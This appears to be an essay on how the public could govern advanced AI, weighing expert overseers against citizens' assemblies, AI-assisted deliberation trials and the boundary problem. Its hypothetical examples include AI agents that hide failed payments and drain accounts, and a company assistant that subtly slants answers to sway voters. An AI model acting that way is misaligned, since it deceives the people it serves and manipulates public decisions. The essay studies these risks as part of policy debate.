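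The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, or three to four days' work. If an assembly began today and the trend continued, models could manage tasks of about 153 hours, or nearly four weeks' work, by the time it reported. Its members might then be giving advice about models very different from the ones they had studied. Legislation can take even longer. According to Ter-Minassian, a Brazilian commission began work on a unified AI bill in March 2022, and the Senate did not pass it until December 2024.

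The 5.7-fold rise is in the length of tasks, and danger doesn't necessarily rise in proportion. Progress is also weaker where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff found none useful.

A slow decision is dangerous only if developers may go ahead in the meantime. If the law forbids a release until the public approves it, a nine-month assembly delays the developer, but nobody faces the new risk while it deliberates. The prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for would work this way. Voters can also make rules in advance. A ban on releasing agents that hide failed payments would apply to next year's models as well as this year's, without another vote.

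The case for an overseer is most convincing in emergencies, because these remedies don't help much with a system that is already running. If the agents start emptying accounts on a Saturday night, no assembly can meet in time. A judge might grant an emergency injunction within hours, but somebody would first have to work out what was happening and bring a case. An overseer that monitored payments and already had the authority to switch the agents off could act sooner.

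Even then, a new institution may be unnecessary. Ter-Minassian cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as an example of experts overriding public opinion in a crisis, but epidemiologists only advised on them. Governments ordered the lockdowns, and voters could remove those governments later. A minister with good monitoring and an emergency power might do the same for AI. The main reason to prefer an independent overseer is that a minister may hesitate to shut down a popular product, or be too eager to shut down a company that has annoyed the government.

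### Manipulation

Suppose the company that makes the contract-signing agents also makes an AI assistant that half the electorate uses. Before the vote, the assistant answers questions about the agents truthfully, but it always puts the benefits first and the risks in the last line. As a result, millions of people lean the same way, and Condorcet's theorem does not cover errors that voters share. The company may have trained the assistant to do this, or it may be an accident that nobody has noticed.

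Other methods are cruder. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook whose contributors discuss deepfakes, social bots and personalised news feeds. Most of the remedies they describe are improvements to democratic procedure, including fact-checking, tools that trace where content came from, and voting methods that reduce the effect of biased AI voting advice. Meeting in person also gives an assembly some protection, because its members hear the same evidence and can question both sides.

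Courts can sometimes step in after a vote. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for one candidate. An overseer could act before people vote. If a fake video of a fatal accident appeared the night before a vote on AI, the overseer could postpone it for two weeks while people learned the truth.

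Giving an overseer the power to postpone a vote would be dangerous, because almost every side that expects to lose thinks the voters have been misled. The overseer would also be a target for manipulation. Deceiving nine officials may be easier than deceiving millions of voters, particularly if all nine use the same AI system to sort through the evidence. It seems safer to give this power to a court that has to hear both sides and publish its reasons.

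### Economic power

Voters can control AI companies only as far as their government can. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) cites three reasons to doubt how well governments can do this, all from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission. Companies can use AI to get around the law, for instance by modelling ways to avoid tax. They can move across borders easily, whereas enforcement is split among small agencies that each cover one territory. Many governments also buy security and surveillance systems from the same companies, which makes these governments reluctant to reveal how the systems work.

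Veitch also argues that autonomous AI is becoming "a-legal", meaning that the distinction between legal and illegal doesn't apply to it. An AI agent is not a legal person, and the threat of punishment doesn't influence it. Veitch concludes that neither courts nor governments, democratic or authoritarian, can hold this kind of power to account. This conclusion is too strong for most AI agents, because the law can hold their owners liable, just as it can make a dog's owner pay for a bite. It is more plausible for another of Veitch's examples, AI agents that run on blockchains and control their own money, since they may have no traceable owner.

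If Veitch is right about the weakness of legal institutions, an overseer won't solve the problem, because it would be another legal institution that depends on companies for information and has no authority abroad. Delaying a release also wouldn't change who owns the data centres or who pays for election campaigns. Competition law, limits on campaign spending and treaties deal with those problems more directly. An overseer could help when the government is a customer. A ministry that runs on a company's software has a reason not to suspend that software, and an overseer with its own staff and budget would not share that reason.

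### Harm to minorities

If a superintelligence did whatever the majority voted for, a majority that decided gay, bisexual and transgender people were mentally ill could order it to "cure" them by rewriting their minds without their consent.

A majority could plausibly hold the belief behind such a vote, since the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Earlier persecutions needed many police officers, doctors and clerks, some of whom refused to take part or warned the victims. A superintelligence might be able to carry out the order without any of them. The people whose minds it had changed might then sincerely thank the majority and vote with it next time. If nobody were left to complain, voters would lose their usual way of finding out that they had made a mistake.

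Better voting procedures can't rule this out, because a majority can be well informed and still cruel. A constitutional right not to have one's mind altered by force is a more natural protection, and it fits Christiano's view that a majority loses its authority when it openly treats some people as inferiors. For the right to work, either the designers would have to build the system to follow the right when a vote conflicts with it, or a court would have to rule before the system acted. A compulsory waiting period between a vote and its execution would give the court time to rule, and no overseer would have to decide when to impose it.

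Courts can also fail. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people in its institutions whom it judged unfit to have children. An expert overseer might well have agreed, because many doctors and scientists of the time supported such laws. An overseer with limited powers could only have postponed the operations, even if it disagreed. Minorities need protection that doesn't lapse after 60 days, but an overseer that could permanently veto the majority's decisions would no longer be limited.

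### Dahl on the knowledge and virtue of guardians

The doctors who supported forced sterilisation knew more medicine than the public but were still wrong about what the state should do. Dahl's case against guardianship explains how this can happen. In an essay adapted from a book on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl says guardians would need moral knowledge to recognise the public good, instrumental knowledge to see how to achieve it, and virtue, which is the ability and the will to pursue it.

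Dahl (1989) argues in *Democracy and its critics* that no group has shown that it has all of these. An expert in one field may be no better than anyone else in another. A physicist can estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but physics doesn't settle whether a country may threaten to kill them. Many questions that look technical also contain moral ones. For example, choosing between a policy with a 1% risk of catastrophe and one with a certain but moderate loss depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Virtue is no easier to guarantee, because power tends to corrupt people, and nobody could remove guardians who had begun to serve themselves.

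Choosing the guardians is also a problem. They are no longer guardians in Dahl's sense if the public selects them and can dismiss them, but if they select themselves, everyone else has to trust their claim that they are fit to govern. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's arguments, replying that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. That is surely true, but it doesn't provide a way to find those people or to keep them honest once they have power.

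Rost raises the possibility that a superintelligence would meet the knowledge requirements that human guardians can't. Current models seem more advanced in instrumental knowledge than in moral knowledge. Newsroom America reports that they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests. This skill is only a rough sign of moral knowledge, however. Even a system that knew what was right might lack the virtue to act on it.

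Dahl's argument rules out any ruler, human or artificial, whom the public can't control, but it allows delegation. Dahl accepts that voters may leave decisions to experts if they keep the final say, much as patients follow a doctor's advice but can still change doctors. The overseer in the example also needs to know much less than a guardian. It has to find out whether the agents hide failed payments, which careful testing can settle, but it needn't know what sort of economy the country ought to have. If the law let it halt any release with "unacceptable" risks, it would need moral knowledge, and voters would have no particular reason to think it had more than they did.

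### Estlund's expert/boss fallacy

Estlund's objection would apply even to guardians who met all of Dahl's requirements. Estlund divides the argument for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on how people made them.
2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions meet this standard.
3. Their superior knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest.

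Estlund grants the first two for the sake of argument and denies the third. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than the patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so rulers need some other justification.

Religion shows why knowing best doesn't give people the right to rule. Suppose that Catholicism is true and that Catholics therefore know best which laws to pass. If knowledge gave people authority, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else, including people who reasonably believe that Catholicism is false. Estlund concludes that a claim to authority must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude crazy and vicious views but include many mistaken ones.

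Estlund doubts that any group's claim to be wiser than the rest could pass this test. In a short version of the argument, published in Cato Unbound (2006), he considers rule by the educated. Even after researchers have controlled for race, class, gender and religion, educated people may share some other bias that nobody has thought to look for. He argues that a reasonable person could suspect such a bias, and that this is enough to defeat their claim whether or not the bias exists.

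Estlund still thinks it matters whether decisions are correct. If fairness were all that counted, a country could toss a coin instead of holding an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. Even a mistaken verdict is binding, within limits, partly because trials are better than chance at separating the guilty from the innocent. Democratic decisions can have authority for a similar reason, without anyone having to accept that some citizens are wiser than others.

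In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to being circular. Caplan has a point about circularity, since Estlund doesn't settle exactly which views are qualified. If the test excluded everyone who doubts the judgment of ordinary voters, democracy would win by definition. But Caplan's answer has a problem too, because both sides in a dispute can claim to know best.

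### Whether halting counts as ruling

An overseer that can only delay or halt decisions doesn't tell people how to live, so it might seem to escape Estlund's objection. Caplan's *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) gives the example of a panel of economists that prevents a majority from imposing a tariff. Caplan argues that the panel is stopping the majority from bossing consumers around more than it is bossing the majority around.

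Brennan makes a similar argument in an article that Econlib (2011) discusses. He agrees that superior knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to power, but proposes an "anti-authority tenet", by which incompetence can be a reason to deny people power over others. On this view, the overseer that suspends the contract-signing agents would be stopping the voters and the developer from exposing other people to a danger, without claiming a right to rule.

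In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund replied to Caplan that a panel that can strike down decisions bosses people, just as a majority does. The panel may have a right to, but "because I know best" can't give it that right. The same seems true of an AI overseer. When it suspends the agents, the developer has to stop selling them for 60 days and customers have to do without. The overseer's skill at testing doesn't entitle it to impose that. A law that voters approved might, roughly as consent entitles a surgeon to operate, although people who voted against the law have not consented.

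Brennan's tenet also leaves a gap, because when one group loses the power to decide, someone else usually gains it. Suppose the voters ban the agents and the overseer suspends the ban for 60 days. The overseer has issued no commands about using the agents, but the developer may now sell them, which exposes suppliers and account holders for two months to a danger they had voted to avoid. Caplan's defence therefore works better for an overseer that can halt only AI releases than for one that can also halt safety laws. Even halting a release can put people at risk. If the suspended system detects tumours, some patients will be diagnosed two months late, and they could fairly put Estlund's question to the overseer.

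## Ways for the public to decide about AI, and what trials found

A limited overseer gets its authority from a law that the public approved, so the arrangement works only if the public can make decisions about AI. The public can decide by referendum, but a yes-or-no vote is poorly suited to writing detailed rules. The ballot measure that approved the contract-signing agents, for example, could hardly have listed every way of cheating a supplier.

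*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty with a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin. A democratic process should count everyone's voice equally, include as many people as possible and give them a chance to think the issue through, and it is hard to do all three at once. A mass vote does the first two, but voters may not have studied the question. An online forum lets many people discuss it, but organised groups can crowd out everyone else. A small assembly gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but leaves out nearly everybody.

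Careful public deliberation can also take a very long time. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and others in the United States argued over the rules for allocating donor kidneys. The 20-year process produced a formula that weighs ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror the population. They hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. The sponsor, usually a government, first writes the question and decides whom the members should represent. It often hires a specialist organisation to run the assembly. Ovadya and colleagues compare this to hiring a company to run an election's voting system.

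The lottery usually has two stages. Gardels's *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving* describes the one in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where organisers invite 1,500 residents at random each year and choose 30 of them for a permanent assembly with rotating members. The second stage is necessary because people who accept an invitation differ from those who ignore it.

Suppose a county wants a 40-member assembly, and 30% of its adults have a degree. It sends out 10,000 invitations and 400 people volunteer, 240 of them graduates. Drawing 40 names at random from the volunteers would produce about 24 graduates, twice their share of the population. So the organisers reserve 12 places for graduates and 28 for everyone else. Graduates who volunteered then have a 5% chance of a place (12 out of 240), while the other volunteers have a 17.5% chance (28 out of 160). The organisers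 have given up equal chances among the volunteers so that the assembly matches the county's share of graduates.

Balancing corrects only for traits the organisers measure. An assembly may have the right number of graduates, pensioners and farmers but too few people who distrust the government, if those people throw the invitation away. That could matter a great deal when the assembly is deciding whether to trust a state agency with the power to switch off AI systems.

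Members then hear from experts and from advocates on each side, and question them. Whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence, because most members will know little else about the subject. Members then discuss the evidence and arguments in small groups, usually with a facilitator who stops confident speakers from taking over. Finally, they bring proposals to the whole assembly for a vote, and passing one often takes more than a bare majority.

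Snohomish County, in Washington State, used this method to consider how its own government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and discussed bias, accuracy, the environmental footprint of data centres and how AI could improve county services. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals with strong consensus. The subject suited a county, which can change how its own offices use AI but could do much less with advice on whether a company should release a new model.

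The effect of a vote depends on what the sponsor is required to do with the result. Ostbelgien's parliament must consider how to enact the assembly's recommendations, but it may decline to enact them. Gardels credits the process with a ban on mobile phones in middle schools and with public money to recruit young people into nursing. In Barcelona, where residents make proposals on a city website called Decidim, officials must accept, amend or reject each recommendation and give their reasons.

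### How software groups opinions and drafts statements

An assembly of 40 people can't be scaled up to 40,000 because nobody could listen to that many speeches. AI-assisted deliberation tries to solve this problem by having software read what everyone writes and look for points on which divided groups may agree.

The simpler kind of software groups opinions. On Polis, an open-source website for this purpose, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software puts people who vote alike into the same group, then looks for statements that every group tends to support. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, scored each statement by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies together the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees:

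GAC = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2) × …

Suppose 65% of participants are in group 1 and 35% are in group 2. If 98% of group 1 and 65% of group 2 like a statement, about 86% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64. A statement that 86% of each group likes has the same overall support but scores 0.74. The method ranks the second statement higher, and neither group has much reason to resent it.

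The Habermas Machine goes further by writing statements itself. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist of public deliberation, and reported their experiments in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model uses what each person wrote to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system runs a simulated election with these predictions. The group members then vote on the winning drafts and write criticisms, which the machine uses to produce a revised set. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

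A group of five people discussing the contract-signing agents shows how the simulated election finds a compromise. Two want a ban, two want an immediate release, and one wants to wait for further tests. The machine drafts a statement for each position, and the second model predicts these rankings:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ban | Release after tests | Release now |
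| 2 | Release now | Release after tests | Ban |
| 1 | Release after tests | Ban | Release now |

"Release after tests" has the fewest first choices, but it beats both a ban and an immediate release by three to two. The researchers used the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the statement that beats every other one-on-one, if there is one. When they removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

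The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants tended to prefer the machine's statements, which took seconds to write, to those of human mediators, which took minutes. The margin was modest; *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56%. Groups were less divided after using the machine, and the researchers replicated their findings with a demographically representative British sample. The first drafts gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. After people criticised the drafts, the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight, perhaps because the people who disliked a draft had the most to say about it.

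The study shows that people will endorse what the machine writes, but not that they would accept a law on that basis, because no government was waiting for the groups' conclusions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. In the example, the two people who wanted a ban may have had a good argument that would have changed the others' minds, and a statement everyone can accept doesn't replace hearing that argument.

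Larger exercises also produce summaries that nobody can easily check. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a consultation on a transit plan that receives 10,000 comments, 200 of them about the plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a category called "community impact" or leave them out, and neither the residents nor the organisers would notice. Summaries also tend to make people sound more united than they are. Weinberg wants organisers to show participants how the software classified their comments and let them flag mistakes. This would help people whose views the software distorted, if they came back to look.

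*Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI has reduced the work of mediators but not that of participants, who still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but if a good argument changed an AI representative's position, the person it represents would not have heard that argument. By contrast, a California bill would specify that AI systems are not "members of the public" under the state's public-records and open-meeting laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

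### What AI companies tried

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology. A "constitution" here is a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company did not track it. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

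The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They then selected statements in order of group-aware consensus, highest first, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest consensus score among the selected statements was 0.723. They then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used.

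About half the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, for instance for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions, including disability, that Huang and colleagues tested. It did about as well on language and mathematics, and people who tried both models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

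These results show that public input need not make a model worse. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its principles, so they couldn't tell whether it did what the public wanted. The organisers also let the model, rather than the public, decide what to do when two principles conflict, which is often the hardest part. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI agent should be helpful to its owner and honest with other people, but somebody still has to decide what it should do when its owner asks it to mislead a supplier.

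*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but notes that it involved a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus protects a minority that is large and distinct enough for the software to recognise as a group. Here the software found just two groups, so people with rare views had no such protection. A few dozen people with the same unusual medical need could have voted against a statement without changing its score much.

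OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants for its Democratic Inputs programme. Their prototypes ranged from deliberative polls to having communities test models for faults, so the programme had no single sample or result. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta ran the largest company trials. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes a 2022 Community Forum on harassment in virtual reality, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries deliberated in small online groups. Meta organised it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team. Two further forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together more than 1,000 people from several countries to discuss generative AI, including how transparent chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep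 people's data. The forums informed Meta's policy and product decisions but did not bind the company.

By 2025, AI could both conduct the interviews and sort the answers. In one week, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. This was far larger than any earlier company trial. But participants didn't hear one another's views, so it was closer to a very detailed survey than to a deliberation. A small internal team, with some outside experts, still wrote the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

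### Taiwan and California

Governments have more authority than companies to act on what people say. Taiwan's online platform vTaiwan, which started in 2015, lets thousands of people discuss an issue at once, such as whether Uber should operate in Taipei, while software maps where their views converge. Gardels counts 26 national issues, more than 80% of which led to government action. This is a much better record than any of the company trials has, although "action" could include steps that differed from what participants asked for or that the government had already planned.

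California modelled its Engaged California programme on Taiwan's. The first pilot followed the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. More than 900 people affected by the fires posted over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 options for the recovery, according to a column in the Miami Herald. Their priorities included burying power lines and improving the water supply in areas at risk of fire. State and local agencies then reported what they were doing about each recommendation, according to Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute helped develop the programme. In a second pilot, more than 1,450 state employees suggested ways to make government work better. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI* says staff recorded the instructions they gave the language models so that auditors can later check how the software produced its summaries.

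The third round, in 2026, was about AI and the first open to every Californian. People filled in an online questionnaire between 7 May and 2 July. *California wants to hear from you on AI*, from the same office, describes the next phase as small online discussion groups, with members drawn by lottery from people who had expressed interest. The California Governor's Office promised in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) that these groups would reflect the state's workforce. The trade publication Government Technology reports that a language model helped staff find themes in the comments and sort them for the final report.

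Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part, in a state of about 39 million. A sample that size can be quite accurate if its members are typical, but these people had volunteered, and drawing lots among volunteers doesn't bring in anyone who never signed up. Someone who had just lost a job to AI had more reason to fill in the questionnaire than someone whose work had not changed.

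Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) summarises the result, which the governor announced on 13 October. The three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The recommendations will "help guide" state policy, which is a weaker commitment than in the fire pilot, where agencies had to say what they were doing about each point. A bill before the California Legislature, AB 2103, proposed making the programme permanent.

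### How much power moved to the public

The Democracy Levels framework, a scale from Ovadya and colleagues, can be used to compare these trials. Each step up the scale moves one more role to the public. Their running example is setting rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | Role that moves to the public | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes them |
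| 1 | Informing the decision | The public makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| 2 | Specifying the decision | The public writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Making it binding | The public's rules take effect unless a procedure fixed beforehand finds them infeasible |
| 4 | Starting the process | An agreed event, such as the deployment of a new model, triggers another binding round |
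| 5 | Governing the process | The public also decides which events should trigger a round and how it should work |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic chose when to hold the exercise, edited the results and decided what to use. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had published in advance its criteria for editing, accepting or rejecting the public's principles. A binding promise to adopt the principles would have raised it to level 3. Neither change would have needed a larger sample or better software.

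California's AI round was also at level 1. The state chose the subject and the date, and it isn't bound by the recommendations. To reach level 2, it could have asked the discussion groups for a finished rule, such as requiring companies to test models for bias before release. The rule would have taken effect unless the governor vetoed it on grounds the state had set beforehand. Participants did suggest bias tests, so such a rule would have been close to what they were already discussing.

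Two programmes at the same level can differ a good deal. California publicly promised to report back, and an elected governor may lose votes for ignoring thousands of residents, whereas Anthropic's participants had no vote to withdraw. Ostbelgien is hard to place because its assembly is permanent, so nobody has to decide each year whether to hold one, but its parliament may still reject the recommendations. It therefore has part of level 4 without having reached level 3. In practice, the five roles don't always move to the public in the scale's fixed order.

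Power is also only part of what makes a process democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, regularly makes binding rulings on individual posts. This puts it at level 4 for those decisions, but its advice on wider policy is at level 1. Meta designed its Community Forums, not the board, to represent the public, and the forums have no binding power. Ovadya and colleagues therefore suggest checking the quality of a process as well as its level. They ask, among other things, whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether they have time to deliberate, whether the process could withstand manipulation, and whether the authority has the legal means to bind itself.

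By those standards, Collective Constitutional AI was not ready for level 3. Its participants voted on one another's statements but never discussed them, and they had little information about how language models work.

### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

Landemore, whose case for the collective knowledge of large groups is one argument for democratic control, thinks the public needs a say much sooner than these experiments are likely to provide one. If there were several years to spare, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible. But transformative AI may arrive before those could finish, so her 2026 plan has three tiers that run at different speeds.

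In the first tier, AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into an interim draft of a global constitution for AI, with separate results for regions that disagree. In the second, people from around the world would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it. The slowest tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

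Landemore argues that the heads of AI companies, rather than elected leaders, may be best placed to organise a global deliberation, and her plan would have them run the first tier. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Google's Gemini has more than 900 million and Meta AI has about a billion. No government or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people. She wants governments and the United Nations to take over in the later stages so that the process doesn't end up belonging to the companies that started it.

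Landemore concedes that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy", since it would rest on a massive but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. But women spent decades campaigning for the vote while living under laws they had no part in making. If AI changes society as fast as Landemore expects, people missing from the first draft may not have that long to get into the next one.

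A consultation through chatbots would also miss people who refuse to use AI, whether because it took their job or because they think it is dangerous. The results would therefore probably make the world look more enthusiastic about AI than it is. Landemore's later tiers could correct this, because organizers can invite people to an assembly by post, but those tiers would start from a text that AI users had shaped.

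If AI models summarised humanity's views unchecked, the draft could drift towards the models' own values. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with respondents to the World Values Survey in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. Landemore suggests having models from several companies work on the draft together, since their disagreements would leave a record for outsiders to examine. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but much less if they lean the same way because developers trained them on similar data.

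The companies also have an interest in the outcome. When a company asks "Who should govern this technology?" through its own product, small differences in wording or in the order of the options could favour an answer that leaves the company in charge. None of the three questions is directly about whether anyone should build superintelligence, which Lazar and Pascal consider the first thing to decide.

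Even a fair result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. States that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. The first tier would be at level 1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, because the companies could read the draft and carry on as before. It could still be useful, because a company that ignored a text with broad support on every continent would at least have to explain itself, and most of the world now has no say at all. Landemore cites citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France as evidence that the slowest tier is practicable. Irish voters repealed their constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, after an assembly had recommended it. But in France, President Emmanuel Macron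 promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter" and then dropped or weakened several.

### Who chose the questions

Critics of these exercises object more to the questions asked than to how the exercises worked. They say the sponsor picks the question and gets credit for listening to the public's answers without risking anything it cares about. The Odyssean Institute makes this complaint about OpenAI's grants, arguing that OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy when it should have asked how to develop those systems democratically. In its call for proposals, OpenAI assumed that the systems would exist.

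Collective Constitutional AI gives the critics more evidence. Of the 21 statements the organisers wrote to start the discussion, seven came directly from Anthropic's existing principles. The organisers also set the length of the public's constitution to match Anthropic's own. They removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because the model couldn't report anything. This was sensible if the task was to train that particular model, but a participant might have meant that Anthropic should build a model that could report crimes, and the exercise had no place for that suggestion.

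The Odyssean Institute also argues that the statements show how little the organisers told people about language models. One of its examples, "AI should be more convenient", is too vague to be of much use. But another, that AI should say when it doesn't know something, is a good principle that an expert might also have proposed.

However, if the 21 opening statements had determined the outcome, the public's constitution would probably have resembled Anthropic's more closely. Huang and colleagues think the opening statements made little difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them and participants added many others. Their reasoning is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the exercise with different opening statements.

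California offers a better test, because the state's questions were narrower than the answers it got. Engaged California (2026) introduced the round with questions mostly about whether AI would displace educated workers, eliminate entry-level jobs or widen the wage gap, and mentioned ethics and privacy only briefly. Yet the themes with the strongest support in the final report were corporate accountability, resources and safety rules. One participant wanted the state to make AI companies "open up their black box". People had evidently used a questionnaire about jobs to talk about who controls the technology. The organisers had also promised to base the live discussion topics on what people wrote, so the public had some influence over the agenda even at level 1.

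The choice of subject is harder to defend in the company trials. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing a decision to the public is strongest when it affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. One of their examples is how safe a powerful model must be before a company may release it. Anthropic asked people about a chatbot's manners and principles, and Meta asked about harassment, transparency and data. These are real issues, but a user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can often switch to another one, while nobody can opt out of a release that goes badly wrong.

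Companies could reply that it makes sense to practise on smaller decisions first, and the weaknesses of Collective Constitutional AI support that argument. It would be more convincing if they said in advance what would make them ready for bigger decisions, because without such a commitment the public can't tell whether a trial is practice or publicity. For example, Anthropic could announce that once an assembly had met certain standards for representation and information, its next recommendation on a release threshold would take effect unless the company published specific reasons for a veto.

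## Which public should decide

Whoever organises a public vote on AI has to choose the voters as well as the question. Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether one of its companies may build a superintelligence. Scientists put the chance of losing control of the system at 2%, and losing control would harm people everywhere. If 30 million of the 50 million voters say yes, less than 0.4% of the world's population has accepted the risk for everybody else.

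People abroad may well object that they should have had a vote too. Another referendum couldn't settle their complaint, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote in it, which is known as the boundary problem. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains that asking a second democratic body to choose the voters risks an infinite regress, since somebody has to choose that body's members too. In the example, the 50 million would probably vote to keep foreigners out and the whole world would probably vote to let them in, so either electorate would confirm its own right to decide.

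In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland. A treaty on the region's future could go to voters in Northern Ireland alone, or to voters in the rest of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be committed democrats and still reject the referendum the other prefers.

Some theorists conclude that the choice of electorate is largely arbitrary, so countries may as well keep the borders they have. Miller disagrees, because people have sometimes made democracy work better by redrawing borders to separate populations that found it hard to live together. Some boundaries are therefore better than others, even if no vote can establish which.

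### Citizens, everyone affected, or everyone subject to enforcement

The most familiar answer is that the company's home country should decide. Its citizens already have an electoral roll and courts, and they can remove a government that misled them about the risk. Arrhenius shows the problem with an example. Suppose the US government plans a nuclear test and asks voters to choose the site. The fallout would harm only Americans if the test were in Nevada, and only Mexicans if it were near the border. Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border site, which is perfectly democratic if only citizens count.

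Voters in the AI referendum would at least share the danger, but they might get far more of the benefit. If the system would double every citizen's income and raise incomes abroad by 5%, a 2% risk of disaster could look acceptable to the citizens and reckless to everyone else.

Arrhenius prefers the principle that everyone "relevantly affected" by a decision should have some influence over it. Icelanders should have no say in the curriculum that a school board sets in Waco, Texas, but they could be entitled to a say in which hair spray Waco's teachers use if it damages the ozone layer. By this test, all eight billion people should have a say in the referendum. Some of them might vote yes in the hope that superintelligence could find a cure they need.

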